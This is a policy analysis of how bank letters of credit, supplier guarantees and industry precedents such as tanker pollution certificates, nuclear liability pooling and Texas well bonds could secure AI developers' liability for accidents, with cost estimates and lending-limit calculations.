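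Pledging cash as collateral costs the developer the difference between its borrowing rate and the interest the cash earns. Suppose new borrowing costs 9 percent, the normal rate on the Broadcom notes, and pledged cash earns 4 percent. Pledging $5 billion then costs the developer about $250 million a year. If the developer fails after a draw, the pledge cuts the bank's loss from $7.5 billion to $4 billion. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a draw and failure in half of draws, the yearly chance of such a loss is 0.5 percent, so the pledge reduces the bank's expected loss by only $17.5 million a year. That reduction would exceed the developer's cost only if the yearly chance were above about 7 percent. The bank might insist on the collateral anyway, because it can't verify the 0.5 percent and its directors don't want to lose $7.5 billion in one year.

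Pledging collateral costs a developer much less while it has more cash than it can use. For Anthropic, $5 billion was less than 5 percent of the cash it held in June 2026, and the money would have earned about as much interest in a pledged account as it did elsewhere. By 2031, when far more of its computing commitments will have fallen due, the same pledge could be hard to afford. A regulator that wants partial collateral should therefore ask for it early and not let the developer take it back when its credit rating improves.

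## How much banks could guarantee, and at what price

Regulators limit how much a bank can have at risk with one customer, which caps the size of a guarantee even when the bank is satisfied with the developer's credit and collateral. They also require the bank to back each guarantee with shareholders' money, which accounts for much of the fee.

### What one bank may risk on one customer

American law has restricted national banks' loans to a single borrower since 1863. According to the Federal Register (1995), a 1982 law raised the limit from 10 to 15 percent of a bank's capital. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lending limits* now allows a bank to lend one borrower up to 15 percent of the bank's capital and surplus, which is roughly its shareholders' equity plus some reserves and long-term debt that can absorb losses. The bank may lend another 10 percent if easily sold collateral fully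 covers the extra amount.

A standby letter counts against this allowance from the day the bank issues it. eCFR's *Lending Limits* (as in force in August 2026) treats a commitment to advance funds under a standby letter as a loan, even if nobody has drawn on it. Commercial letters of credit, which the bank expects to pay in the normal course of trade, don't count against the allowance.

A bank with $200 billion of capital and surplus, which only a handful of American banks have, could issue a $30 billion letter of credit for one developer, less anything it has already lent to that developer. With the right collateral, it could promise another $20 billion. Listed shares, listed bonds, money market funds and bullion qualify, but chips, unpaid invoices and model weights do not. Anthropic's shares might qualify now that they trade on an exchange, if a shareholder pledged them. The collateral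 must stay worth at least as much as the extra amount, so if an accident pushed the share price down, the bank would have to demand more collateral right afterwards.

The limit does not apply to any part of a loan secured by a segregated cash deposit at the bank. A bank could therefore legally issue a letter of any size if the developer deposited the full amount, but the bank would then be extending no credit.

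A separate Federal Reserve rule covers whole banking groups, including their securities businesses. Groups with at least $250 billion of assets, and some smaller ones, may not have more than 25 percent of their tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' equity) at risk with one counterparty. The rule adds together loans, letters of credit, derivatives and securities. Once the total passes 5 percent of tier 1 capital, the group must also check whether other counterparties depend so heavily on that one that it should treat them as a single risk. A company that exists only to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic might well count as dependent on Anthropic in this way.

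Few banks would issue guarantees close to these limits. If the bank in the example issued a $30 billion letter, paid it in full and recovered only 40 percent, it would lose $18 billion, or 9 percent of its capital, on one customer.

### What a letter costs the bank

A bank advances no money when it issues a standby letter, so its main cost is the capital it must have available to absorb losses. Regulators convert the letter's value into an equivalent loan amount, multiply that by a risk weight for the type of customer, and require capital equal to a percentage of the result.

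When calculating its capital requirement, a bank counts the full amount of a letter of credit that covers a customer's failure to pay money, but only 50 percent of one that covers a failure to do a job, such as finishing a bridge. An accident letter would probably count in full, since it pays when the developer has not paid damages. American rules give nearly all companies a risk weight of 100 percent. The capital required, as a percentage of the risk-weighted amount, varies from bank to bank, but 10 percent is a reasonable round figure for a large one.

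For a $20 billion letter, the bank needs $20 billion × 100% × 100% × 10%, or $2 billion of capital. If its shareholders want a 12 percent return, the bank has to earn $240 million a year on the letter, which is 1.2 percent of its face value.

This calculation leaves out tax and the interest the bank earns by investing the $2 billion, but the two can cancel out. With a 25 percent tax rate, the bank needs to earn 16 percent before tax to give shareholders 12 percent. If the capital earns 4 percent in safe investments, the fee for the letter still has to supply the other 12 percent.

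The bank would add its expected loss to the fee. If there is a 1 percent chance of a draw each year, the developer fails after half of draws, and the bank loses 60 percent when it does, the expected loss is $60 million a year. The fee would then be $300 million a year, or 1.5 percent of the guarantee, before the bank's expenses.

Only a fifth of that fee depends on how safe the developer is. If the developer halved its chance of an accident, and the bank could verify this, the expected loss would fall by $30 million, which would lower the fee by only 10 percent. Fees therefore reward care less than they would if banks charged only for expected loss.

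The 10 percent figure also assumes that the letter is a small part of a large and varied set of loans, so that interest and fees from the rest cover an occasional large loss. A $20 billion letter is not small for any bank. A very cautious bank might set aside capital for the whole $12 billion it could lose. To earn a 12 percent return on that capital, it would have to charge $1.44 billion a year, or 7.2 percent of the letter's amount. A realistic price for one bank acting alone is probably between 1.5 and 7.2 percent.

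Anthropic could afford either fee. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to more than $67 billion a year, so the lower fee would be about 0.4 percent of that and the higher one about 2 percent. Finding banks willing to risk $20 billion would be much harder than paying their fee.

### The capital rules in late 2026

American capital rules were changing in late 2026, but the changes would not greatly affect a letter of credit covering an AI accident. In March, the Federal Reserve (2026) considered three proposals. The first would finish applying the international Basel III agreement on bank capital to the largest banks, the second would adjust requirements for traditional lending at most other banks, and the third would change the surcharge on banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder,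 2026) reported on December 1 that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote that month. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the surcharge rule was also nearly complete.

The Federal Reserve estimated that the March proposals would reduce the core capital required of all banks by $20 billion to $21 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. At a capital requirement of 10 percent, that would support about $200 billion of letters of credit. But banks could use the capital for any kind of lending or pay it out to shareholders, and they would be unlikely to put it all behind one AI developer. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposals, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". They would matter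 to victims too, because a bank with less capital is a weaker guarantor.

The new Basel rule could make letters of credit cheaper for the developers that need them least. It allows a risk weight of 65 percent for investment-grade companies in countries whose rules do not rely on credit ratings. If the final American rule does the same, the capital charge on a letter for Google would fall from 1.2 to 0.78 percent, while Anthropic, which has no investment-grade rating, would still pay 1.2 percent.

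Two other changes are already final. A looser leverage ratio, which sets capital against a bank's total exposure regardless of risk, took effect on April 1, 2026. The Federal Reserve (2025) expected it to lower the requirements of the affected holding companies by less than 2 percent. This change matters mostly for letters with full cash collateral, which carry little or no risk weight but still count towards total exposure. In September, the Federal Reserve voted to average the results of its annual stress tests over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The results help set each large bank's capital requirement, so a bad result on AI loans in one year's test would now raise the requirement more gradually.

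### One billion, 20 billion and 200 billion

The table uses the same assumptions for three sizes of letter. The last row shows how large a bank would have to be to issue each letter alone and without collateral, calculated by dividing the letter's size by 15 percent.

| | $1 billion letter | $20 billion letter | $200 billion letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $100 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
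| Yearly charge for capital | $12 million | $240 million | $2.4 billion |
| Yearly expected loss | $3 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| Capital and surplus one bank would need | $6.7 billion | $133 billion | $1.33 trillion |

The expected losses are less reliable for the largest letter. A developer is less likely to cause $200 billion of harm than $1 billion, but much more likely to fail if it causes the larger amount.

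A few dozen American banks are large enough to issue the $1 billion letter. Perhaps four could legally issue the $20 billion letter alone, but none seems likely to want to. No bank could issue the $200 billion letter, because that would take a bank several times the size of JPMorgan Chase, the largest in the country.

Banks share large risks through syndicates. Either each bank promises the beneficiary its own share, or one bank issues the whole letter and the others agree to cover part of any loss. The issuing bank need not count the parts it has passed on toward its lending limit, provided the others share losses in proportion and cannot demand their money back from it. If the issuing bank funds the whole loan and does not receive the others' money by the end of the next business day, the missing part counts as its own loan to the developer.

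A letter from a single bank is simpler for the trustee, who makes one demand and receives one payment. The issuing bank takes the risk that another member of the syndicate won't pay. If each bank instead makes a separate promise to the trustee, the trustee takes that risk. With twenty banks promising $1 billion each, the trustee could receive $19 billion instead of $20 billion if one failed.

Bank syndicates have handled sums larger than $20 billion. In 2015, 21 banks agreed to lend the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev $75 billion to buy a rival. But the brewer had steady sales and a good credit rating, and it planned to replace most of the loan with bonds, so the banks expected to be at risk for only months. A letter of credit covering AI accidents might need renewing for more than a decade, and it would not be replaced with bonds.

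A $200 billion letter of credit is more than even a very large syndicate could provide. The eight largest American banking groups have roughly $1.1 trillion of tier 1 capital, so the legal limit of 15 percent would allow them a combined $165 billion. All American banks together have around $2.5 trillion of equity, which puts their limit at about $375 billion. The letter would use more than half of that, and if the banks lost 60 percent of the letter's value, the $120 billion loss would equal about two-fifths of the industry's profits in a normal year. Foreign banks could help, but most would also want to keep their shares small. If fifty large banks around the world each took $1 billion, which would be remarkable for a customer without an investment-grade rating, the letter would reach $50 billion.

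### Letters of credit for the power grid

Banks already issue large letters of credit for the AI industry, but these don't cover accidents. Data centers need power lines and substations that cost utilities billions of dollars. If a builder abandons a site after the utility has started work, ordinary customers may have to pay for that work through their electricity bills. Utilities therefore ask for security in advance, and builders would rather provide a letter of credit than tie up cash.

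Switch, a data center builder, obtained $3.5 billion of letters of credit from 15 lenders. It pays roughly 2 percent a year, or about $70 million, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives published in August 2026. The French bank Natixis and the Spanish bank BBVA led the deal. The lenders committed the full sum, and Switch enlarged the deal within weeks. At the time, banks and builders were discussing about $10 billion of such arrangements.

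If the banks' capital costs 1.2 percent, the 2 percent fee leaves 0.8 percent for losses, expenses and extra profit. For an accident letter with a 60 percent loss on failure, that 0.8 percent would cover expected losses if the yearly chance of an unreimbursed draw was below about 1.3 percent. A bank could reasonably believe the chance is that low for a developer with as much cash as Anthropic has now.

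The 15 lenders behind the $3.5 billion letter took an average of $233 million each. At that size, a $20 billion letter would need 86 lenders and a $200 billion letter would need 858. Some of the 15 could have taken more, and a better-known customer might attract larger shares. Still, bankers regarded $3.5 billion as unusually large for this kind of letter.

Some banks are also hesitant because they sometimes issue these letters before the builder has a tenant or has financed the project. Advisor Perspectives reports that Morgan Stanley has told builders it sets a high bar for leading such deals. A few builders that could not get bank support have approached private lenders instead. Banks that take part hope to win other work from the builders, such as advising on mergers. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer banks far more of that work than Switch can, so some banks might accept a low fee for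 an accident letter to keep them as clients.

### Guarantees from chipmakers and Google

Companies that supply AI developers have given much larger guarantees. The table shows the main guarantees as they stood in early December 2026, along with the Switch letters.

| Guarantor | What it backs | Most it could pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 lenders | Switch's payments to utilities | $3.5 billion | Committed |
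| Broadcom | Senior debt for Anthropic's chips, first deal | $29 billion | Agreed in June |
| Broadcom | Senior debt for Anthropic's chips, second deal | About $43.5 billion | Announced in October, with chips due from 2027 |
| Google | Anthropic's rent at a Kentucky site | Depends on unpaid rent; the leases are worth about $19 billion over 20 years | Agreed in November |
| Nvidia | The value of OpenAI's Ohio site | $105 billion | Signed in August |

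Broadcom guarantees debt of the financing companies that lease chips to Anthropic. 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* reports that investors in the first deal received about 5.75 percent a year on $24 billion of senior notes backed by Broadcom, and about 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion of junior notes without its backing. Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults and the sale of the chips does not raise enough to repay the senior lenders. Its risk falls as the senior debt is paid down to zero over five years.

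The gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of the guarantee, because senior lenders would be safer even without it. If Anthropic defaulted and the chips sold for $20 billion, the senior lenders would receive all of it and the junior lenders none. Without Broadcom's promise, the senior notes would probably have paid between 5.75 and 8.5 percent. The junior rate is a better guide to what investors charge for depending on Anthropic itself, and KBRA reportedly gave its BB+ rating in connection with this junior debt.

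Like a bank, even a very profitable company can guarantee only so much debt. In the second deal, worth $63 billion, Broadcom again backed the senior debt. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says its support equals the whole senior portion, which KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* puts at about $43.5 billion. Together, the two guarantees could cost Broadcom $72.5 billion. In May it had $19.6 billion of cash and $65 billion of its own debt. S&P thought the first guarantee would hurt Broadcom's credit slightly, and Moody's warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short period.

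Google has agreed to back some of Anthropic's rent. The clearest case in Brinsa (2026), *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, is a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, where TeraWulf is preparing three data centers for Anthropic. Google's promise lets TeraWulf borrow to build them. During the first six years, Google must keep backing a lease if its chips at the site could use 50 percent or more of the electricity set aside for Anthropic's machines. By June, according to 张, Anthropic had also arranged for Google to back leases at five sites.

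Nvidia's guarantee changed the most before signing. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) relayed reports that Nvidia might back $250 billion of lease and construction costs for a site in Ohio. By August, press reports put the figure below $120 billion. The contract Nvidia signed on August 17 capped the guarantee at $105 billion.

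More than half of the reduction in Nvidia's guarantee came from covering less of the site. The signed guarantee applies to 4.25 of the planned 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Nvidia has an option to extend it to the rest. The maximum per gigawatt fell by only about a fifth, from $31 billion to $25 billion. Some commentators, however, saw the reduction as a loss of confidence in OpenAI. In Patrizio (2026), *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, the analyst Alan Howard said the original risk was making Nvidia's investors very nervous.

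The change in terms was more important. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that Nvidia promises the buildings will hold a certain value, not that OpenAI will pay its rent. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, the owner, SB Energy, must first try to find another tenant at the same price and then try to sell the buildings. Nvidia pays only any remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay.

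Nvidia was also discussing a guarantee for Nscale, a cloud company that wants to borrow money for a data center Anthropic plans to use. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reported that the companies had not signed the guarantee.

### Why chips and rent are easier to guarantee than damages

A $20 billion guarantee for an AI developer looks almost ordinary beside these deals, but they differ from a guarantee covering accidents in ways that matter to any guarantor.

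The guarantors know what they could owe and roughly when. A lease sets the rent for each month, and a loan has a repayment schedule. Broadcom can calculate today how much senior debt will be left in 2029. Damages have no schedule, so a developer might owe nothing for twelve years and then $30 billion in one year. A letter can cap the bank's payment, but the cap doesn't help the bank estimate how likely it is to pay the full amount.

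A default on a chip or building deal also leaves assets that can be sold. If OpenAI stops paying rent on buildings worth $10 billion and the owner sells them for $7 billion, the guarantor loses $3 billion. A bank that pays $10 billion to people injured in an accident has only its claim against the developer and whatever collateral it took earlier. This comparison somewhat understates the risk of the chip deals, because a collapse in demand for AI would leave many owners trying to sell similar chips and buildings at the same time.

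The banks behind Switch's letters face less risk of a very large loss because the letters cover separate sites. Suppose the $3.5 billion of letters covered ten sites at $350 million each, and each site independently had a 2 percent yearly chance of failing. The chance of three or more failing in a year would be less than 0.1 percent, so the banks would very rarely have to pay more than $700 million. A single $3.5 billion letter covering an accident, with a 2 percent yearly chance of a draw, would have the same average cost, but the banks would have to pay the full $3.5 billion in one year out of fifty on average. In practice, Switch's sites are not independent, since a fall in demand for computing could lead it to abandon several at once.

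Broadcom, Google and Nvidia also gain from the transactions they guarantee. NVIDIA (2026) says it will be the exclusive supplier of AI computing at the Ohio site. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) report in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that the company is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Broadcom hopes to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, which could mean chip sales of up to $700 billion. A supplier can accept an expected loss on a guarantee if it earns more than that on the chips, whereas a bank issuing an accident letter earns only a fee of perhaps 2 percent and some goodwill.

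If a law barred developers from releasing a frontier model without security for damages, a chipmaker would lose sales whenever a customer could not obtain that security. The chipmaker might therefore promise to reimburse the bank for part of any payment under the guarantee. It would then have to accept a liability that is harder for it to predict than the price of its own chips.

Banks have shown little sign of wanting to take on the developer's risk by itself. In Broadcom's first deal, banks bought a senior portion that Broadcom backed and accepted an interest rate only one percentage point above that on US government debt. They relied mainly on Broadcom, just as the lenders in the SoftBank deal relied on SoftBank. Anthropic's credit line is the best counterexample, but its lenders took security.

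### If the issuing bank fails

Victims who rely on a letter of credit depend on the bank's survival, and deposit insurance does not protect them if it fails.

The US Supreme Court held in *FDIC v. Philadelphia Gear Corp.* (1986) that a standby letter of credit backed only by the customer's unsecured promise to repay is not an insured deposit. Philadelphia Gear sold goods to a customer on credit and held a standby letter for $145,200 from Penn Square Bank of Oklahoma. The customer had given the bank no cash, only an unsecured note promising to repay any draw. Penn Square failed in July 1982, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, refused to pay Philadelphia Gear's drafts. The Court rejected the company's claim to deposit insurance by six votes to three, because Congress had meant to protect money entrusted to a bank and nobody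 had entrusted any to Penn Square in exchange for this letter.

Even a finding in the seller's favour would have been little help to victims of a large AI accident, since deposit insurance now covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account. The treatment of their uninsured claim matters more. The FDIC often sells a failed bank's business to a stronger bank, which may take over its letters of credit. But the FDIC can also repudiate contracts it considers burdensome, and it then owes only direct damages, measured as of the date the bank failed. If the accident happened after that date, a court might well decide that those damages were zero. Even victims with a valid claim would be paid only after depositors, including uninsured ones.

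Under that order of payment, a developer that had pledged cash at the issuing bank could be repaid before the victims. Suppose it deposited $5 billion to support a $10 billion letter. If the bank failed and the FDIC repudiated the letter, the developer could claim its $5 billion back as a depositor. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to keep the collateral in government bonds with a separate custodian and to give the trustee a claim on it if the bank fails.

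Commercial contracts often require the issuing bank to have a credit rating of at least A-, and give the customer perhaps a month to replace a bank that falls below it. The hazardous waste rule sets no minimum rating. It requires only that the bank have authority to issue letters of credit and that a government agency regulate and examine those operations. A minimum rating would be sensible for a $5 billion letter, but a downgrade can come too late. Moody's downgraded the parent of Silicon Valley Bank from A3 on March 8, 2023, and the bank failed two days later.

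Having a second bank confirm the letter is more reliable, because the trustee can then demand payment from either bank. The confirming bank mainly takes the risk that the issuing bank will fail, rather than the risk that the developer will. Regulators usually give claims on American banks a risk weight of 20 percent, so the confirming bank's capital charge is a fifth of the issuing bank's. For a $20 billion letter, the confirming bank's charge is $48 million a year, or 0.24 percent of the letter's value.

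The second bank would also face a limit on how much it could confirm. Under the Federal Reserve's single-counterparty rule, one of the largest banking groups can risk no more than 15 percent of its tier 1 capital on another. A group with $200 billion of tier 1 capital could confirm up to $30 billion for another such group, if it had no other exposure to that group.

Confirmation by a second bank protects victims poorly if the same event damages both banks. Citigroup and Morgan Stanley helped arrange both Anthropic's credit line and its $63 billion chip financing. If an accident turned customers and governments against AI in general, banks could face draws on letters of credit covering the accident, losses on chip loans, and claims from utilities as builders abandoned data centers, all within a few months.

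Suppose a bank with $200 billion of capital has $2 billion in a letter of credit covering a developer's accident liability, $2 billion in the developer's credit line, $5 billion in chip loans and $1 billion in letters of credit to utilities. If it lost 60 percent of these exposures, it would lose $6 billion, or 3 percent of its capital, and would easily survive. A bank with $20 billion of capital and the same exposures would lose 30 percent of its capital and might fail. Large banks are therefore much safer guarantors, even though they are also the most involved in financing AI. After such a shock, the greater risk to victims would probably be surviving banks refusing to renew their letters of credit, rather than banks failing to pay.

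An accident in which an AI system emptied bank accounts or disabled payment systems might also cause the issuing bank heavy losses, just as its customers tried to withdraw their money and the trustee demanded $5 billion. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring letters from several banks in different countries and limiting the share from any bank that also finances the developer's computing. That limit would make a large syndicate harder to assemble, because it would exclude or restrict several of the few banks big enough to lead one.

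## Industries that already accept bank guarantees for accident liability

Owners of oil tankers, nuclear reactors, oil wells and coal mines must show that they could pay for damage or clean-up, and the rules allow them to use a bank guarantee. Where their choices are known, most have instead relied on an insurer, a surety or their own finances.

### Oil tankers

Article VII of the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, an oil spill treaty that most maritime countries have joined, requires the owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk to maintain "insurance or other financial security, such as the guarantee of a bank". A government checks the security and issues a certificate, and member countries must keep tankers without a certificate out of their ports.

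The owner is strictly liable for pollution, but only up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The treaty states the limits in special drawing rights, a unit of account worth roughly $1.40. The limit is 4.51 million units for a tanker of up to 5,000 gross tons and rises by 631 units for each additional ton, to a maximum of 89.77 million, or about $125 million. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, it is 64.5 million units, or about $90 million. The owner loses this protection only by causing the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result. A bank could therefore use the ship's papers to work out the most it might have to pay.

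Even so, nearly all owners get their security from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners. The clubs in the main international group cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Owners already need a club to cover injured crew, damaged cargo and collisions, so the pollution certificate costs them little extra. A bank would charge separately for a guarantee. If it charged only the 1.2 percent a year that its capital might cost, a $90 million guarantee would cost the owner more than $1 million a year. The owner would also have to repay the bank after a spill, whereas a club bears the loss itself.

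A bank would also face severe wrong-way risk, because many tankers belong to companies that own nothing else. The *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its owner was a Maltese company with no other ships. The owner's club guaranteed the owner's full limited liability, about €13 million, and an international fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea paid most of the compensation. A bank in the club's place would have paid the same €13 million and would have had almost nobody to recover it from.

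Victims of a spill can sue the insurer or bank directly. The insurer or bank may argue that the owner was not liable, for instance because an act of war caused the spill, or that the owner caused it by wilful misconduct. It can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner is bankrupt or has stopped paying premiums. Its liability stays limited even if the owner has lost the right to limit its own.

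This right settles what document an injured person must show the bank, since a judgment against the bank itself is enough. But it makes the bank's promise much more like an ordinary guarantee than a standby letter of credit, because the bank would have to go to court over whether oil had ruined a particular oyster bed. Banks issue standby letters to avoid that kind of dispute. For people harmed by AI, a direct right to sue would be most useful against an insurer, which already employs people to contest claims.

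Victims must sue within three years of the damage and no later than six years after the accident. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH bill has no such outer limit, so a guarantor of an AI developer would be exposed to claims for much longer.

### The 1994 dispute over American certificates

The United States never joined the convention. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which set its own liability limits and certificate requirements. Under the Act, owners can use insurance, surety bonds, guarantees, letters of credit or proof that they can pay by themselves. For large tankers, the original limit was $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a ship of 100,000 tons. An owner could lose that limit through gross negligence or by breaking a federal safety rule, and states could impose unlimited liability under their own laws.

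The clubs refused to give the guarantees that the certificates required. They had accepted direct lawsuits under the convention, but feared that American courts would take away their usual defences and perhaps hold them liable for more than the stated sum. The Coast Guard still required tankers to comply by December 28, 1994. Some in the industry predicted that tankers would stop delivering oil to the United States.

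The tankers kept coming because new companies, most of them in Bermuda, began to sell the guarantees. Owners kept their club insurance and added a guarantee. The new guarantors could take on this risk because they expected the clubs to pay for most spills, so they would lose money mainly if a club refused to pay and the owner could not.

Under this arrangement, the guarantor assured the government of payment, and the club bore the loss. An AI developer might do the same by obtaining a bank's letter guaranteeing payment and assigning the bank the proceeds of an insurance policy. The bank would then depend less on the developer's survival for repayment, though it would have to either bear the risks the insurer excludes or leave them out of its letter.

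The dispute is also a weak reason to discount predictions that a security requirement would stop AI releases. It is weak because the new guarantors had thousands of ships to cover, while a company founded to guarantee frontier developers would have about five possible customers and would lose about a fifth of its market if one left.

### Nuclear power

American reactor owners share the cost of each other's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. The first is $500 million of insurance for each site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers provide $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge. Owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay victims more.

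Reactor owners can spread a large payment over several years, because the yearly charge cannot exceed $24.7 million per reactor. If an accident caused $8 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, leaving $7.5 billion, or about $79 million per reactor. At the maximum rate, owners would take a little over three years to pay it. The cap makes payment easier for owners but slows compensation for victims, since the whole industry would contribute at most $2.3 billion a year.

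A bank could easily guarantee one of these shares because it would know the maximum payment and how fast it could fall due. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs nine-tenths of the time and sells power at $50 a megawatt-hour earns about $394 million a year, so the largest yearly charge is about 6 percent of its revenue. The owner also has no duty to cover others who fail to pay, since the statute, in OpenJurist's copy, limits a licensee's charge to its pro rata share of the claims and costs. Under the ARCH bill's joint and several liability, a bank's customer could have to cover others who fail to pay, so the bank would have to study the customer's rivals too.

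The sharing rule also removes most of the wrong-way risk. After an accident at one reactor, the owners of the other 94 owe almost all the money in the second layer, and most of them still have working power stations. An accident would ruin the bank's customer only if it happened at that customer's own plant or led the government to close reactors across the industry.

Federal regulations allow a bank to take this role. Under NRC's *§ 140.21 Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, a rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, each owner must show every year that it has guaranteed its share in one of six ways:

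- a surety bond
- a letter of credit
- a revolving credit or term loan
- government securities in escrow
- a certified financial statement showing enough cash, or enough cash flow within three months
- another guarantee that the commission approves

Reactor owners have generally chosen whatever tied up the least money. They relied on financial statements until the late 1990s, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The power company Entergy then asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to accept its contract with American Nuclear Insurers, the insurance companies' joint pool. The commission agreed and extended the option to all owners. By 2021, every power reactor used liability insurance from that pool for both layers, according to NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 140*.

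The bond with the insurers is mostly the owner's own promise to pay. GAO found that if owners defaulted, the insurers would cover up to three defaults or $30 million in one year and then try to recover the money. After that, the commission could pay the missing shares and claim them back from the owners. The government therefore plays roughly the same role as a bank, with the same right of recourse, but without charging the fee a bank would.

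Subsidiaries were a weak point because a parent company might have avoided paying its subsidiary's share. In 2004, limited liability companies owned 31 of the 103 operating plants. The insurers required a letter of guarantee from a parent or affiliate with enough assets, but the commission did not. Commission officials thought that every owner could pay, but they did not examine in depth whether each could pay its share, and GAO declined to endorse their view. A regulator of AI developers could adopt nearly the same requirement as the insurers.

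The US nuclear liability system has never had a severe test. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million of payments, well within the first layer of coverage. The Congressional Research Service compares the liability limits with damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which three reactors released radiation. Damages to the public there have exceeded $90 billion, while the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

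The shared layer also took decades to build. In 1957, private insurers offered $60 million and the government promised another $500 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the commission by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). Congress added the owners' shares in 1975, at $5 million per reactor. The owners' shares and private insurance replaced the government's promise only in November 1982, when the eightieth large reactor received its licence and brought their total to $560 million.

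### Oil and gas wells in Texas

The best evidence of how a security requirement changes an industry comes from Texas. An oil company must plug its wells after it finishes using them, because an open well can leak into groundwater. A company with few assets can instead take the last of the oil, go bankrupt and leave the well for the state to plug. These wells are called orphans.

A Texas law passed in 2001 required nearly every well operator to provide security. LegalFix's *Subchapter D. Prevention of Pollution*, a copy of the Texas code, lists bonds, letters of credit and cash deposits among the accepted forms. An operator could cover all its wells with $25,000 for ten or fewer, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. The state uses the money to plug wells and clean up pollution, not to compensate neighbours whose water is spoiled.

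*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses the law's staggered start to measure its effects. Each operator renews its licence annually in a month that the state assigns, and the requirement applied from its first renewal in or after March 2002. An operator with a March renewal therefore needed security eleven months before one with a February renewal, for reasons unrelated to how it ran its wells. This allowed Boomhower to compare operators that already needed security with similar ones that did not yet need it, at the same oil price.

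About 10 percent of operators would normally have left the industry at renewal. The requirement raised that by five or six percentage points, and nearly all the extra departures were of small firms. These figures, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, show the percentage of operators leaving in each year from March to February:

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002, when the requirement began | 2003 |
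|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Third fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The bottom fifth of operators by revenue earned less than about $26,600 a year, so even the lowest blanket bond was close to a full year's sales. Some may have left early, since their exit rate had already risen in 2001, when the law passed.

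Among the smallest 80 percent of operators, oil and gas output fell by about 5 percent when the requirement took effect at renewal. Boomhower found no measurable effect at renewal in the three years before or the three years after, when there was no new requirement. Many operators also transferred wells in the month of renewal or the two months before it. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks that production may have done society more harm than good.

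Once the requirement covered all operators, those leaving the industry abandoned about 0.025 wells for each lease they ran, down from about 0.08. The total fell from about 16 orphan wells a month to 3, and violations of state rules fell by about 23 percent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. The evidence on orphan wells and violations is somewhat weaker than that on exits and output, because it compares the industry before and after the law, and other things changed too.

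The sums were far too small to pay for a large failure. When Weatherly Oil and Gas went bankrupt in 2019, it left Texas a bill of almost $10 million, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Its blanket bond would have had to cover at most $250,000. Private victims can fare worse. According to Inside Climate News, the city of Midland accused a small company, Heritage Standard, of contaminating an aquifer the city owned. The state ordered the company to clean up, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

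Yet the requirement improved behaviour, because a driller had to persuade an issuer to guarantee its obligations. Even for a $25,000 guarantee, an issuer checks the operator's accounts and record, and charges more or refuses if they are bad. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this effect, and Texas provides unusually good evidence of it. This suggests that a modest guarantee might make AI developers more careful, even if it could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

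The Texas result may not carry over easily to frontier AI, though. Boomhower's revenue figures come from 8,235 operators, so an issuer could compare each applicant with thousands of others. A bank assessing a frontier developer has no such pool to compare it with. The Texas requirement also worked largely by driving out firms that could hardly afford $25,000, and the state could lose hundreds of the worst operators without running short of oil. Every frontier developer could afford a modest guarantee.

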